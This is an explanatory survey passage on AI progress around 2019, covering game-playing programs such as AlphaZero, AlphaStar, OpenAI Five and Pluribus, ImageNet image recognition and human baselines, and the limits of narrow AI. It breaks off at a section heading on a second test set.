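# Where machine intelligence stood around 2019: games and image classification against curiosity and creativity

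## What was being compared in 2019?

By 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) programs had beaten top players at Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II, and had surpassed a human benchmark for labelling photographs. They could not choose a worthwhile question for themselves, learn a new task from a handful of examples, or form new concepts as people do. Researchers used this contrast to judge how far AI had come toward general intelligence.

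### Basic terms

Most of the programs behind the recent results were neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and sends a result to the next layer. To label a photograph, a network takes in the colour values of its pixels and produces a score for each possible label. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them in many small steps to improve the output. The network can learn to recognise a cat this way without anyone writing a rule for what one looks like.

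In supervised learning, the network trains on examples labeled with the right answer. If it scores "dog" above "cat" for a photograph labeled "cat", the training procedure adjusts its weights so that "cat" would score slightly higher next time. ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators created in 2009, supplied the examples for much of the work on vision. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. The program acts and receives a numerical reward (for points in a game, say, or a win at the end), and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from the London company DeepMind, used both methods. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by reinforcement learning against other versions of itself.

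A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. "Human-level" performance means that a system did as well as some person or group of people on such a test, but those people differ from one test to another. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, part of an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, says in a footnote that its human figure for ImageNet comes from a single person annotating images. For SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, the human baseline came from workers hired online. For skin cancer, it came from 21 board-certified dermatologists.

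Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a fixed set of tasks. General intelligence is the ability to learn and handle a wide range of tasks, including ones that neither the system nor its makers prepared for. In *The limits of machine intelligence*, a September 2019 essay in EMBO Reports, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues illustrated the difference with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. They argued that a person is more intelligent than AlphaGo because the person can apply the same mental resources to a much broader set of tasks, not because of speed or skill at arithmetic. They extended the point to animals, citing social learning in bees and tool use in crows and their relatives.

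### The milestones

The Index lists occasions when AI reached or beat human-level performance. The table gives them in order, with the year the Index assigns to each.

| Year in the Index | Task | Result as the Index reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Othello | BILL beat the highest-ranked US player in 1989; Logistello won all six games against the world champion in 1997 |
| 1995 | Checkers | Chinook beat the world champion |
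| 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| 2011 | *Jeopardy!* (quiz show) | IBM's Watson beat two former winners |
| 2015 | Atari video games | A DeepMind system reached human level on most of 49 games |
| 2016 | ImageNet | Error below 3%, against about 5% for a human |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 2017 | Skin cancer | Classification comparable to 21 dermatologists |
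| 2017 | Speech recognition | Microsoft and IBM came close to human parity on one set of recordings |
| 2017 | Poker | Libratus and DeepStack beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em |
| 2017 | Ms. Pac-Man | A Maluuba system reached the maximum score of 999,900 |
| 2018 | Chinese–English translation | Microsoft reached human-level quality on news stories |
| 2018 | Capture the Flag | A DeepMind agent exceeded the win rate of strong human players |
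| 2018 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five beat amateur teams |
| 2018 | Prostate cancer | A Google system graded samples with 70% accuracy, against 61% for general pathologists |
| 2018 | Protein structure | DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted shapes more accurately than earlier methods |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar beat a top professional |
| 2019 | Diabetic eye disease | A system detected it more accurately than specialists |

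Eleven of the eighteen entries are games, counting the quiz show. Games have scoring rules and ranked opponents, so a win is easy to announce and date. The AlphaFold entry involves no comparison with people.

Some of the dates need correcting. Othello is listed under 1980, although both wins in its entry came later. The year for checkers is 1994, whether the milestone is Chinook's world title or its win over Derek Oldbury. Schaeffer (2019), who wrote Chinook, dates the title to 18 August 1994 in *World Checkers Champion*. Marion Tinsley, who had lost seven games in more than four decades, was playing a rematch against the program in Boston and withdrew through illness after six games, all of them draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. The title passed to Chinook, although it never won a match against Tinsley. Chinook defended the title against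 Don Lafferty in January 1995 with one win and 31 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *Man vs. Machine World Championship*. It had beaten Oldbury, who held the ordinary human title after Tinsley resigned it, by three wins to none in a test match in April 1994, but the two sides kept the score secret until the Boston match was over.

AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in May 2017, not in March as the Index says. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, wrote about the event in Wuzhen on 27 May, and Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that AlphaGo won all three games. The Index correctly dates Libratus's poker win to January 2017. Play ended on 30 January after 120,000 hands, with the program $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The research paper *DeepStack*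 (2017) reports that the University of Alberta's poker program played 33 people from 17 countries between 7 November and 12 December 2016, whereas the Index gives February 2017 and 11 opponents.

These errors are a matter of months, except for the date on the Othello entry. The Dota 2 entry is a more serious error because it understates what machines had achieved. The Index says that OpenAI Five had failed to beat a professional team at Dota 2, a five-against-five team game. OpenAI Five's opponents in 2018 were already well above the ordinary amateur. OpenAI described one team as being in the 99.95th percentile of players, with four members who had played professionally. OpenAI (2019) then reported two straight wins over OG, the reigning world champions, in a match that OpenAI's *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019) dates to 13 April 2019. The Index quotes other scores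 from as late as September 2019, after that match.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), published in January, reports that the company's StarCraft II program beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 on 19 December 2018. That version played one of the game's three races on one map and saw all visible parts of the map at once. MaNa beat a later prototype that had to move a camera as people do. By October 2019, according to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019), a new version with a camera and limits on how fast it could act ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the three races.

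### What a win did and did not carry over

The Index warns at the start of its list that the tasks are highly specific and that the achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks".

The game results support this and show how small a change could count as another task. In 2018 OpenAI Five won its first two games against the strong human team and lost the third, after the audience deliberately picked an awkward set of characters for it. The version that beat the world champions could handle 17 characters. OpenAI had tried training with 25, but the program did not improve fast enough to reach professional level in time. AlphaStar needed a separate network for each race within the same game.

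Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside humans without further training, which surprised its makers. DeepMind also used the same training method for all three StarCraft races and expected it to work in other fields. But the Index's warning concerns the finished systems, and a method that works for many games can still produce programs that each play only one. "Say nothing" is a little too strong for the cooperative Dota games and about right for the rest of the list.

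### What was missing

The clearest gap was in learning from few examples, since the game programs learned from so many. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of simulated Dota over ten months of training. OpenAI noted that so much experience can be impractical to get outside a game or simulation, and described reducing the amount as a next challenge.

The Omniglot Challenge, which the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake devised, used handwritten characters to test directly how well a model forms new concepts. A single model had to recognise a new character after seeing it once, break it into parts, draw fresh examples of it and make up whole new characters. The AI Index reported notable progress over three years on recognition, the task most like image labelling, and less on the other four tasks. Even on recognition, neural networks still trailed a different kind of model, Bayesian program learning,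 which represents each concept as a small program and infers it from the example.

The Index barely mentions curiosity, but the lack of it made some of the games on its list harder for programs. One of the Atari games still "significantly out of reach" in the 2015 work was Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long, exact series of moves before scoring. A program that learns only from reward has nothing to learn from until it happens to score. StarCraft II was similarly difficult because a player takes thousands of actions before winning or losing. DeepMind judged that a system without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding good strategies, so it supplied that knowledge by having AlphaStar imitate people.

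Results on tests of common sense were middling in 2019, three years after the win over Lee Sedol. The best system scored 75.28% on a test of open-ended questions about pictures, where people also fall well short of 100% because they disagree and misspell. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge used real school science questions, mostly with four answers to choose from. Its harder part contained only questions that two simple word-matching programs had got wrong, and the top score on it in September 2019 was 67.7%.

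### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over many millions of years, so these skills are intricate, but they feel effortless because they run below awareness. Abstract reasoning is recent and less developed, and it feels hard mainly because people are not very good at it. The same argument extends to setting sensible goals and noticing what is interesting, which is close to curiosity. The paradox only partly fits the milestones. Labelling photographs depends on perception, which Moravec considered an old skill, yet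 machines passed the human figure on ImageNet before they beat the best players at Go. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict which will prove hard. The order of events on the Index's list gives his objection some support.

### The search for a better test

Narayanan's point about what researchers choose to work on also applies to what they measure. The Index ends its chapter on technical performance by asking how to measure tasks on which AI is making no progress. It observes that many measures exist because developers can already build systems that at least partly solve the task. A skill that no system shows tends to have no leaderboard or performance curve. The milestones of 2019 therefore came with dates and scores, while much of the evidence that other abilities were missing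 was an absence of results. A reader who relied on the charts alone would have formed too optimistic a view of AI.

Shevlin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, drawing on psychology and philosophy. They thought most current benchmarks, including ImageNet and StarCraft, measured narrow tasks and did not indicate general intelligence. Some older tests were meant to measure general intelligence, such as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. But these tests lost credibility because the systems that did well on them typically used techniques that did not carry over to other problems. Chess and Go also lost credibility as tests of general intelligence, once programs showed that playing them does not require it.

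This reasoning risks making machine intelligence impossible to demonstrate, if every test a machine passes is then judged not to have required intelligence. The essay proposed setting the conditions in advance. Its authors had just launched the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition based on experiments from animal research. A program could explore a simulated arena with realistic physics, then faced tasks it had never practised, such as getting round an obstacle to reach a reward or keeping track of an object that had gone out of sight. Success would depend on transferring what it had learned in the arena. The essay described the competition as only a first step, though an important one.

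The essay also reported progress on two old weaknesses. Networks that learned a second task used to lose the ability to do the first, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting, and researchers had begun to prevent it by locking the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. Techniques for "learning to learn" showed promise for classifying images from a few examples. But the essay argued that each advance was narrow, and that only a system combining many of them would come near general intelligence. It left open whether that would take radically new ideas or just bigger networks and more computing power, and predicted that the next decade would be crucial in settling the question.

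Most of that decade has now passed, and the second possibility looks stronger than many people expected in 2019. In 2023 OpenAI reported that one language model, GPT-4, scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers and in the 99th percentile or higher on a national biology olympiad semifinal. Its design was largely a scaled-up version of one that existed in 2019. Exams are benchmarks too, so the Index's caution about inferring ability from a score still applies. But this single system could handle a far wider range of subjects than anything on the 2019 list, and by 2026 leading models were scoring above 90% on several popular tests of this sort. Shevlin and colleagues were right about the systems they described, and later results have supported their refusal to rule out scale, although the later systems owe something to new training methods as well as to size.

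## How did programs beat the best human players?

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through an enormous number of possible move sequences and scoring the positions they led to. Human experts had chosen the features that went into the score, such as the value of each piece, and tuned how much each one counted.

Nobody found a comparable set of rules for judging a position in Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so Go programs had to learn to judge positions. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and surprised commentators with its Move 37, began by learning from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against copies of itself, a method called self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero,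 which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero has few parts, and understanding it makes most of the ideas behind the period's other game programs easier to follow.

### How AlphaZero chose a move

AlphaZero started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network produced a probability for each move, called the move prior, and an estimate of the final result, called the value. The prior was a first guess at how good a move was, made before looking ahead. The value ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Because the weights were random, the priors and values were meaningless before training.

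The program looked ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position with branches of its own. Each simulation starts at the root and follows branches until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network supplies priors and a value for that position, and the program uses the value to update each move's average value along the path. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move.

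No program can follow all the branches, so it needs a rule for where to look next. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is its prior. "Visits" is the number of simulations that have followed this move, and "total visits" is the number of visits to all the moves available from the position. The constant c controls how much the priors and visit counts matter compared with the average value.

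Suppose that c is 1, that the search has made 100 visits to three moves, and that average values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Visits | Prior (P) | Average value (Q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| B | 19 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The square root of 100 is 10, so the second part of move C's score is 0.3 × 10 / 2 = 1.5, and adding Q gives 2.00. Move A has twice the prior, but after 80 visits its second part is only 0.6 × 10 / 81, or 0.07. The program therefore searches C next even though A has the better average, because a single visit is weak evidence about C. If C's average stayed at 0.50, the program would run 31 simulations in a row on C before returning to A, but bad results would make it return sooner.

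*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full rule for a later program, MuZero. In that rule, c starts at 1.25 and grows with the number of visits, but it reaches only about 1.29 after 800 visits, so treating it as a constant changes little.

When the search ended, AlphaZero played the move with the most visits. Visit count is more reliable than average value because a single lucky visit can give a move a high average. In training games, the program chose moves at random in proportion to their visits and added noise to the priors at the root, which made it try moves it would otherwise have overlooked.

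### How it learned from its own games

In self-play the same network chose the moves for both sides. At the end of each game the program had two records to learn from: the final result, and the share of visits that each search had given to each move. Training adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

The first term compares the final result z with the network's estimated value v. The second compares the search's visit shares π with the network's priors p, and it shrinks as the priors get closer to the visit shares. If a search gave half its visits to a move with a prior of 0.3, training would raise that prior.

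This works because a search that uses the network generally finds better moves than the network alone. The network learns to predict the search's result, so the next search starts from better predictions. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new version of its network only after that version won 55% of games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, though 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games during that time. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72. AlphaZero also beat Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws. In chess it examined about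 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so the network's prior move probabilities were evidently steering the search toward moves worth examining.

The result in Go was less decisive. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, far less time than DeepMind's strongest Go programs. Still, the same method with almost the same settings had produced superhuman play in three different games. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

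### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero could look ahead because its makers had given it the rules, so it could work out the position that would follow each move. Video games do not usually come with a simulator that a program can run forward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a method that worked without looking ahead. Its network, DQN, took in images from the screen and estimated how much future reward each joystick action would bring. The program stored its past experience and trained on random samples of it. DQN needed no hand-written description of the game, and an improved version produced the 2015 Atari results on the AI Index's list of milestones.

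MuZero combined the two approaches by learning a model of the game and searching inside it. One part of its network converted the board or the recent screens into an internal state, a set of numbers. A second part took an internal state and a possible action, and predicted the reward and the next internal state. A third part produced move priors and a value from any internal state, as AlphaZero's network did from a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained all the parts together to predict rewards, results and search choices over five steps of play. The training did not require the internal state to resemble a board or a screen, so the model could leave out whatever did not affect the result.

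MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of human testers, although a program can have a high median and still do badly at the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge. A version that used less training data reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. The best earlier method had reached 431% with the same number of frames.

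MuZero learned without knowing the rules, except that it received the list of legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it predicted. In Go, its search kept improving when it ran for ten seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training. But in Atari games the gains from searching levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate.

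### A league of opponents

At each step in StarCraft II, a player must choose from about 10²⁶ possible actions. The player also sees only the areas near their own units, whereas chess and Go players can see the whole board. AlphaStar's network therefore kept a running memory of the game, which helped it act on what it had seen earlier.

Ordinary self-play also struggles when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program may learn a new strategy that beats its current self, then forget how to deal with an old one. To prevent this, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues built a league of opponents, which they describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its main agents played against each other and against past versions of all the league's agents, with extra games against the opponents they found hardest. Other agents,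 called main exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Twelve agents were in training at any time, and over 44 days the league produced almost 900 saved players.

AlphaStar also depended heavily on first imitating human games. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players, and during reinforcement learning it was penalized for straying too far from human-like play. In shortened test runs, an agent trained without any human data earned a rating of 149, compared with 418 for the game's own "very easy" computer opponent and 1,540 for an agent trained with all the human data. One obstacle to learning without human games was that a program skilled only with ground units would do worse at first if it built aircraft.

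### Five players and much more computing

OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, showed how far existing methods could go with more computing power. A 45-minute game of Dota 2 has about 20,000 decision points, compared with roughly 80 moves in a chess game. OpenAI used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without tree search. OpenAI reported that the network was 20 times larger than AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long.

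Five copies of the network controlled the five characters on a team. Each copy received nearly the same information, plus an input that identified its own character. The team played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. Winning came too late in a game for the network to learn efficiently from that reward alone, so the designers also rewarded earlier events, such as collecting resources. They subtracted the other team's rewards from each team's own, so that a team gained only by doing better than its opponents.

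Hand-written rules also determined which items the program bought, and the network received data about the game directly instead of reading the screen. The match excluded items that let a player control several extra units at once, and the program could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters. It did beat the world champions twice, but at a reduced version of Dota 2. DeepMind emphasised that AlphaStar, by contrast, reached StarCraft's top league without restrictions on the game.

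Both the game and the code kept changing during training, so OpenAI developed ways to transfer a trained network into a modified one without losing its skill, and did this more than twenty times. It then trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game. This took about a fifth of the computing, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions. Much of the original computing had evidently gone into working out how to train the program.

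### Poker with six players

Poker hides information too, and a good player has to bluff sometimes, so they cannot always play the same cards the same way. Programs for two-player poker, such as Libratus, handled this by approximating a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option at random a third of the time. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows such a strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

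This guarantee does not hold with more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with a game in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each choose a different one will not end up evenly spaced. For Pluribus, their program for six-player Texas hold'em, they gave up on a theoretical guarantee and aimed to beat strong professionals in practice.

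Pluribus built its basic strategy through self-play, using counterfactual regret minimisation. It played a simulated hand, then went back over one player's decisions and calculated what each alternative would have earned. If the current strategy earned $100 on average and raising would have earned $300, the program added 200 to a running total for raising, called its regret. It then chose actions with higher regret more often. To keep the task manageable, Pluribus treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time, although the rules allowed any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000.

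During play, Pluribus searched for a better strategy for the current situation. It could not search as a chess program does, because the value of a move in poker depends on how predictably the player makes it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always choosing rock seems harmless against an opponent who plays at random, but it loses once the opponent notices and switches to paper. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold, then balanced its strategy across all of them so that its bets revealed less about its cards.

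Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that Pluribus won money over 10,000 hands in 12 days, playing against five humans at a time. They were drawn from 15 professionals who had each won at least $1 million in tournaments. Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus had against single opponents, but it needed far less computing. It worked out its basic strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server, at a cost of about $144 in cloud computing. Libratus had used over a thousand times as much processor time.

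### Why games suited these methods

These games had exact rules and a score, and a program could practise them for as long as its makers could pay for the computing. Because the rules were exact, a computer could play whole games without a human, and Pluribus could replay a hand with a different decision, which no human player can do at a real table. A computer could use the score to check automatically whether a change had helped. Losing did no harm, so a program could begin with random moves and lose millions of times. A program that played against itself always had a suitable opponent, because the opponent improved along with it.

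OpenAI hypothesised that its methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain was the other's loss, as long as hundreds of thousands of copies of it could run in parallel. These conditions exclude most human work. A driver, for instance, cannot practise by crashing, and a simulator leaves out some of what happens on a real road. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the Google researcher Chollet (2019) cited a finding that even 30 million recorded driving situations were too few to teach a network to drive by imitation alone.

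### How the champions lost

OpenAI wanted to know whether creative opponents could find a weakness in OpenAI Five, so it opened the program to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, days after the match with the world champions. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Many of its wins came from opponents quitting early, but it still won about 99% of the other games. Roughly 45,000 years of simulated practice had still left gaps, and 29 of the 3,193 teams that played won a total of 42 games. Chollet wrote that within days, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. The two accounts are compatible because a reliable strategy that only a few teams know barely changes an average over thousands of games, although it matters a great deal to anyone relying on the program.

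AlphaStar's opponents had little chance to study it, because it played under anonymous accounts and its final evaluation included only 30 games for each race. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that they had not directly measured how easily people could exploit it over repeated games.

Small changes to Atari games were enough to defeat some trained agents. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) describes an agent trained to score over 400 points in Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. When the researchers altered the picture in four ways that would not trouble a human player, the agent never scored more than 3 points on the altered versions. *Surprising Negative Results for Generative Adversarial Tree Search* (2018) reports a similar failure in the table-tennis game Pong. The researchers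 made the game easier by halving the size of the opponent's paddle, but their agent, an improved form of DQN, fell to −21, the lowest possible score. It needed about five million steps to adapt, as many as it had taken to learn Pong.

Other evidence on Breakout is less stark. *ToyBox* (2018) found that agents coped well when the ball started at unusual angles but were poor at aiming for the last few bricks. Its successor, *Toybox* (2019), examined a celebrated tactic that observers had taken for a high-level strategy, in which an agent opens a tunnel through the wall and lets the ball bounce around behind it. The agents sent the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged, which suggests a habit more than a plan. These studies show that an agent could score highly having learned very little about how balls and paddles behave. Because they tested different agents and different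 changes, they do not establish that every Atari program was equally fragile.

Later work found similar weaknesses in self-play programs. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents in simplified poker and other small games by having an opponent remove some of their moves. Removing carefully chosen moves did much more damage than removing moves at random, and the gap was wider in the larger poker games. The agents did not recover with further training. The largest poker game tested had 5,531 states, so the result may not apply to a program on the scale of Pluribus.

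The most striking failure came in Go. KataGo, a freely available program that learns through self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat it. Their main method was to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture it before KataGo responded to the danger. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), these programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat them. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to defeat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

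The attack still worked when KataGo searched further ahead, making ten million visits for each move. Silver and colleagues had argued that tree search is robust because it averages many of the network's estimates, so their errors tend to cancel out. But averaging would not help if the network misjudged nearly every position containing such a ring in the same direction, which may have happened here.

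KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by adapting an existing attacker to each new version. Against the version from December 2023, a new attacker won 65% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. Against a version from May 2024, another won 56% even at 65,536 visits. The retraining had made attacks less successful, but eight years after the first superhuman Go programs, KataGo could still lose more than half its games to a strategy that people can easily handle.

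### Did the methods leave the game board?

In November 2019 Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not yet found any use outside board games. This was fair, although researchers had already applied other forms of planning to logistics and chemical synthesis, as Schrittwieser and colleagues pointed out. MuZero appeared later that month and extended the method to video games. In poker, Carnegie Mellon University had granted licences to two companies founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who helped create Pluribus. The licences showed commercial interest but not yet a practical result.

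Chollet's observation did not hold for long. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later work that used MuZero to control video compression. In 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, an AlphaZero-style program trained to find faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, a search framed as a single-player game. For four-by-four grids in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications, while the best known method needed 49. In 2023 a related program, AlphaDev, discovered shorter routines for sorting small lists, and engineers added them to a widely used C++ library.

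AlphaProof, another DeepMind program based on AlphaZero, learned to write mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer could check them line by line. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, though some solutions took up to three days.

These successes depended on much the same conditions as the victories in games. A computer can count the multiplications in an algorithm, time a sorting routine or check a formal proof, so a program can make millions of attempts and receive a reliable score for each. Only the training method carried over from Go, so each new program had to learn its own task. The method remained much harder to use where people must judge the result, or where each attempt costs money or could hurt someone.

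## How well could machines recognise images?

A program learning to label photographs needs people to supply the correct labels, whereas a Go program can generate its own practice games. ImageNet provided more of these labels than earlier collections, and an annual competition based on it became the main measure of progress in computer vision.

### The ImageNet task

The competition ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and workers hired online checked what each one showed. Groups trained their programs on about 1.2 million of them, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then scored the programs on 100,000 new photographs whose labels they kept secret. Some categories are simple, such as "banana", but the photographs also cover more than 120 breeds of dog.

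Image recognition programs are usually scored by top-1 or top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy counts only the program's first guess, while top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the first five guesses. Suppose a photograph is labelled "tabby cat", and a program's best guesses, in order, are "Egyptian cat", "tabby cat", "tiger cat", "lynx" and "grey fox". This answer is wrong by top-1 scoring but right by top-5, which the competition used. Each photograph has only one official label even if it shows several objects, and with five guesses a program can name another object first and still be right.

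### How a convolutional network learns

Almost all entries from 2013 onward used convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer contains small grids of weights, called filters, which the network slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies each number under the filter by its weight, adds up the results, and usually replaces a negative total with zero.

A 3×3 filter with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right detects one kind of vertical edge. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the weighted total is 3 where the image is dark on the left and bright on the right, and 0 where it is evenly lit. Where the bright side is on the left, the total is −3, which is set to 0.

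Filters need few weights because the network uses the same ones across the whole image. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a network whose first layer has filters seven pixels wide and seven high. Each needs 147 weights to cover the three colours, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 224×224 image would need 150,528. A filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner also detects it elsewhere in the picture.

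In the first layer of a trained network, He and colleagues found mostly detectors for edges and textures. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to combinations of edges and patches over larger areas. The last layer produces a score for each of the 1,000 categories. Backpropagation works back through the layers to calculate how each weight affected the error in these scores, so that training can adjust the weight.

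More layers generally helped, but very deep networks were hard to train. If every layer shrinks the signal a little, almost nothing is left after thirty of them. He and colleagues worked out how large the random starting weights should be to prevent this:

standard deviation = √(2 / n)

Here n is the number of inputs to each unit. For a 3×3 filter over 64 channels, n is 576 and the standard deviation is about 0.059. The 2 makes up for the signal lost when negative totals become zero. An older rule used 1 instead, which made the weights too small by a factor of √2 in each layer. Over thirty layers, these factors multiply to about 33,000. A 30-layer network learned nothing under the older rule but trained under the new one.

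### From 28% error to under 3%

The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two US universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
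| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

In 2012, a convolutional network called AlexNet won with an error almost ten points lower than the next best team's 26.2%. Within a year, nearly everyone had abandoned the hand-designed features that the early winners had used.

Training an accurate network also became much cheaper. The AI Index reports that reaching 93% top-5 accuracy, roughly the level that won in 2014, cost $2,323 in cloud computing in October 2017 and about $12 by September 2018.

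### Where the human figure came from

The usual figure for human error, 5.1%, comes from one person, the first of two annotators. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. The first annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing up to five categories for each. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list.

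Labelling took about a minute per photograph, though some breeds of dog and species of bird took several minutes. GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8% on the first annotator's 1,500 photographs, so a well-practised person was still more accurate in 2014.

In February 2015 He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, which came later that year.) The difference was only 0.16 percentage points, and with a sample of 1,500 photographs, the annotator's measured error could easily be a full point too high or too low. The 4.94% came from combining several networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71%, worse than the annotator's.

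People do better in combination too. The two annotators had 204 photographs in common, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. This count is optimistic, since someone would have to know which annotator to believe, and the sample is small. But it suggests that the first annotator's 5.1% was far from the limit of human ability. By 2017 SENet's 2.25% was clearly better than that 5.1%, and it is fair to say that machines had won at this task as the competition defined it. Kaiming He and colleagues had already cautioned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general.

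The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistake. Confusing similar breeds or species accounted for 37% of the annotator's errors but only 7% of the network's. Not realising that a category was available accounted for 24% of the annotator's errors. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, accounted for 21% of the network's errors and none of the annotator's. The network also did worse on photographs with colour filters, and on paintings, sketches and toys. Although the annotator was better at what most people would call seeing, the network had learned the list of categories and the dog breeds, which accounted for a large part of its advantage.

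### A second test set

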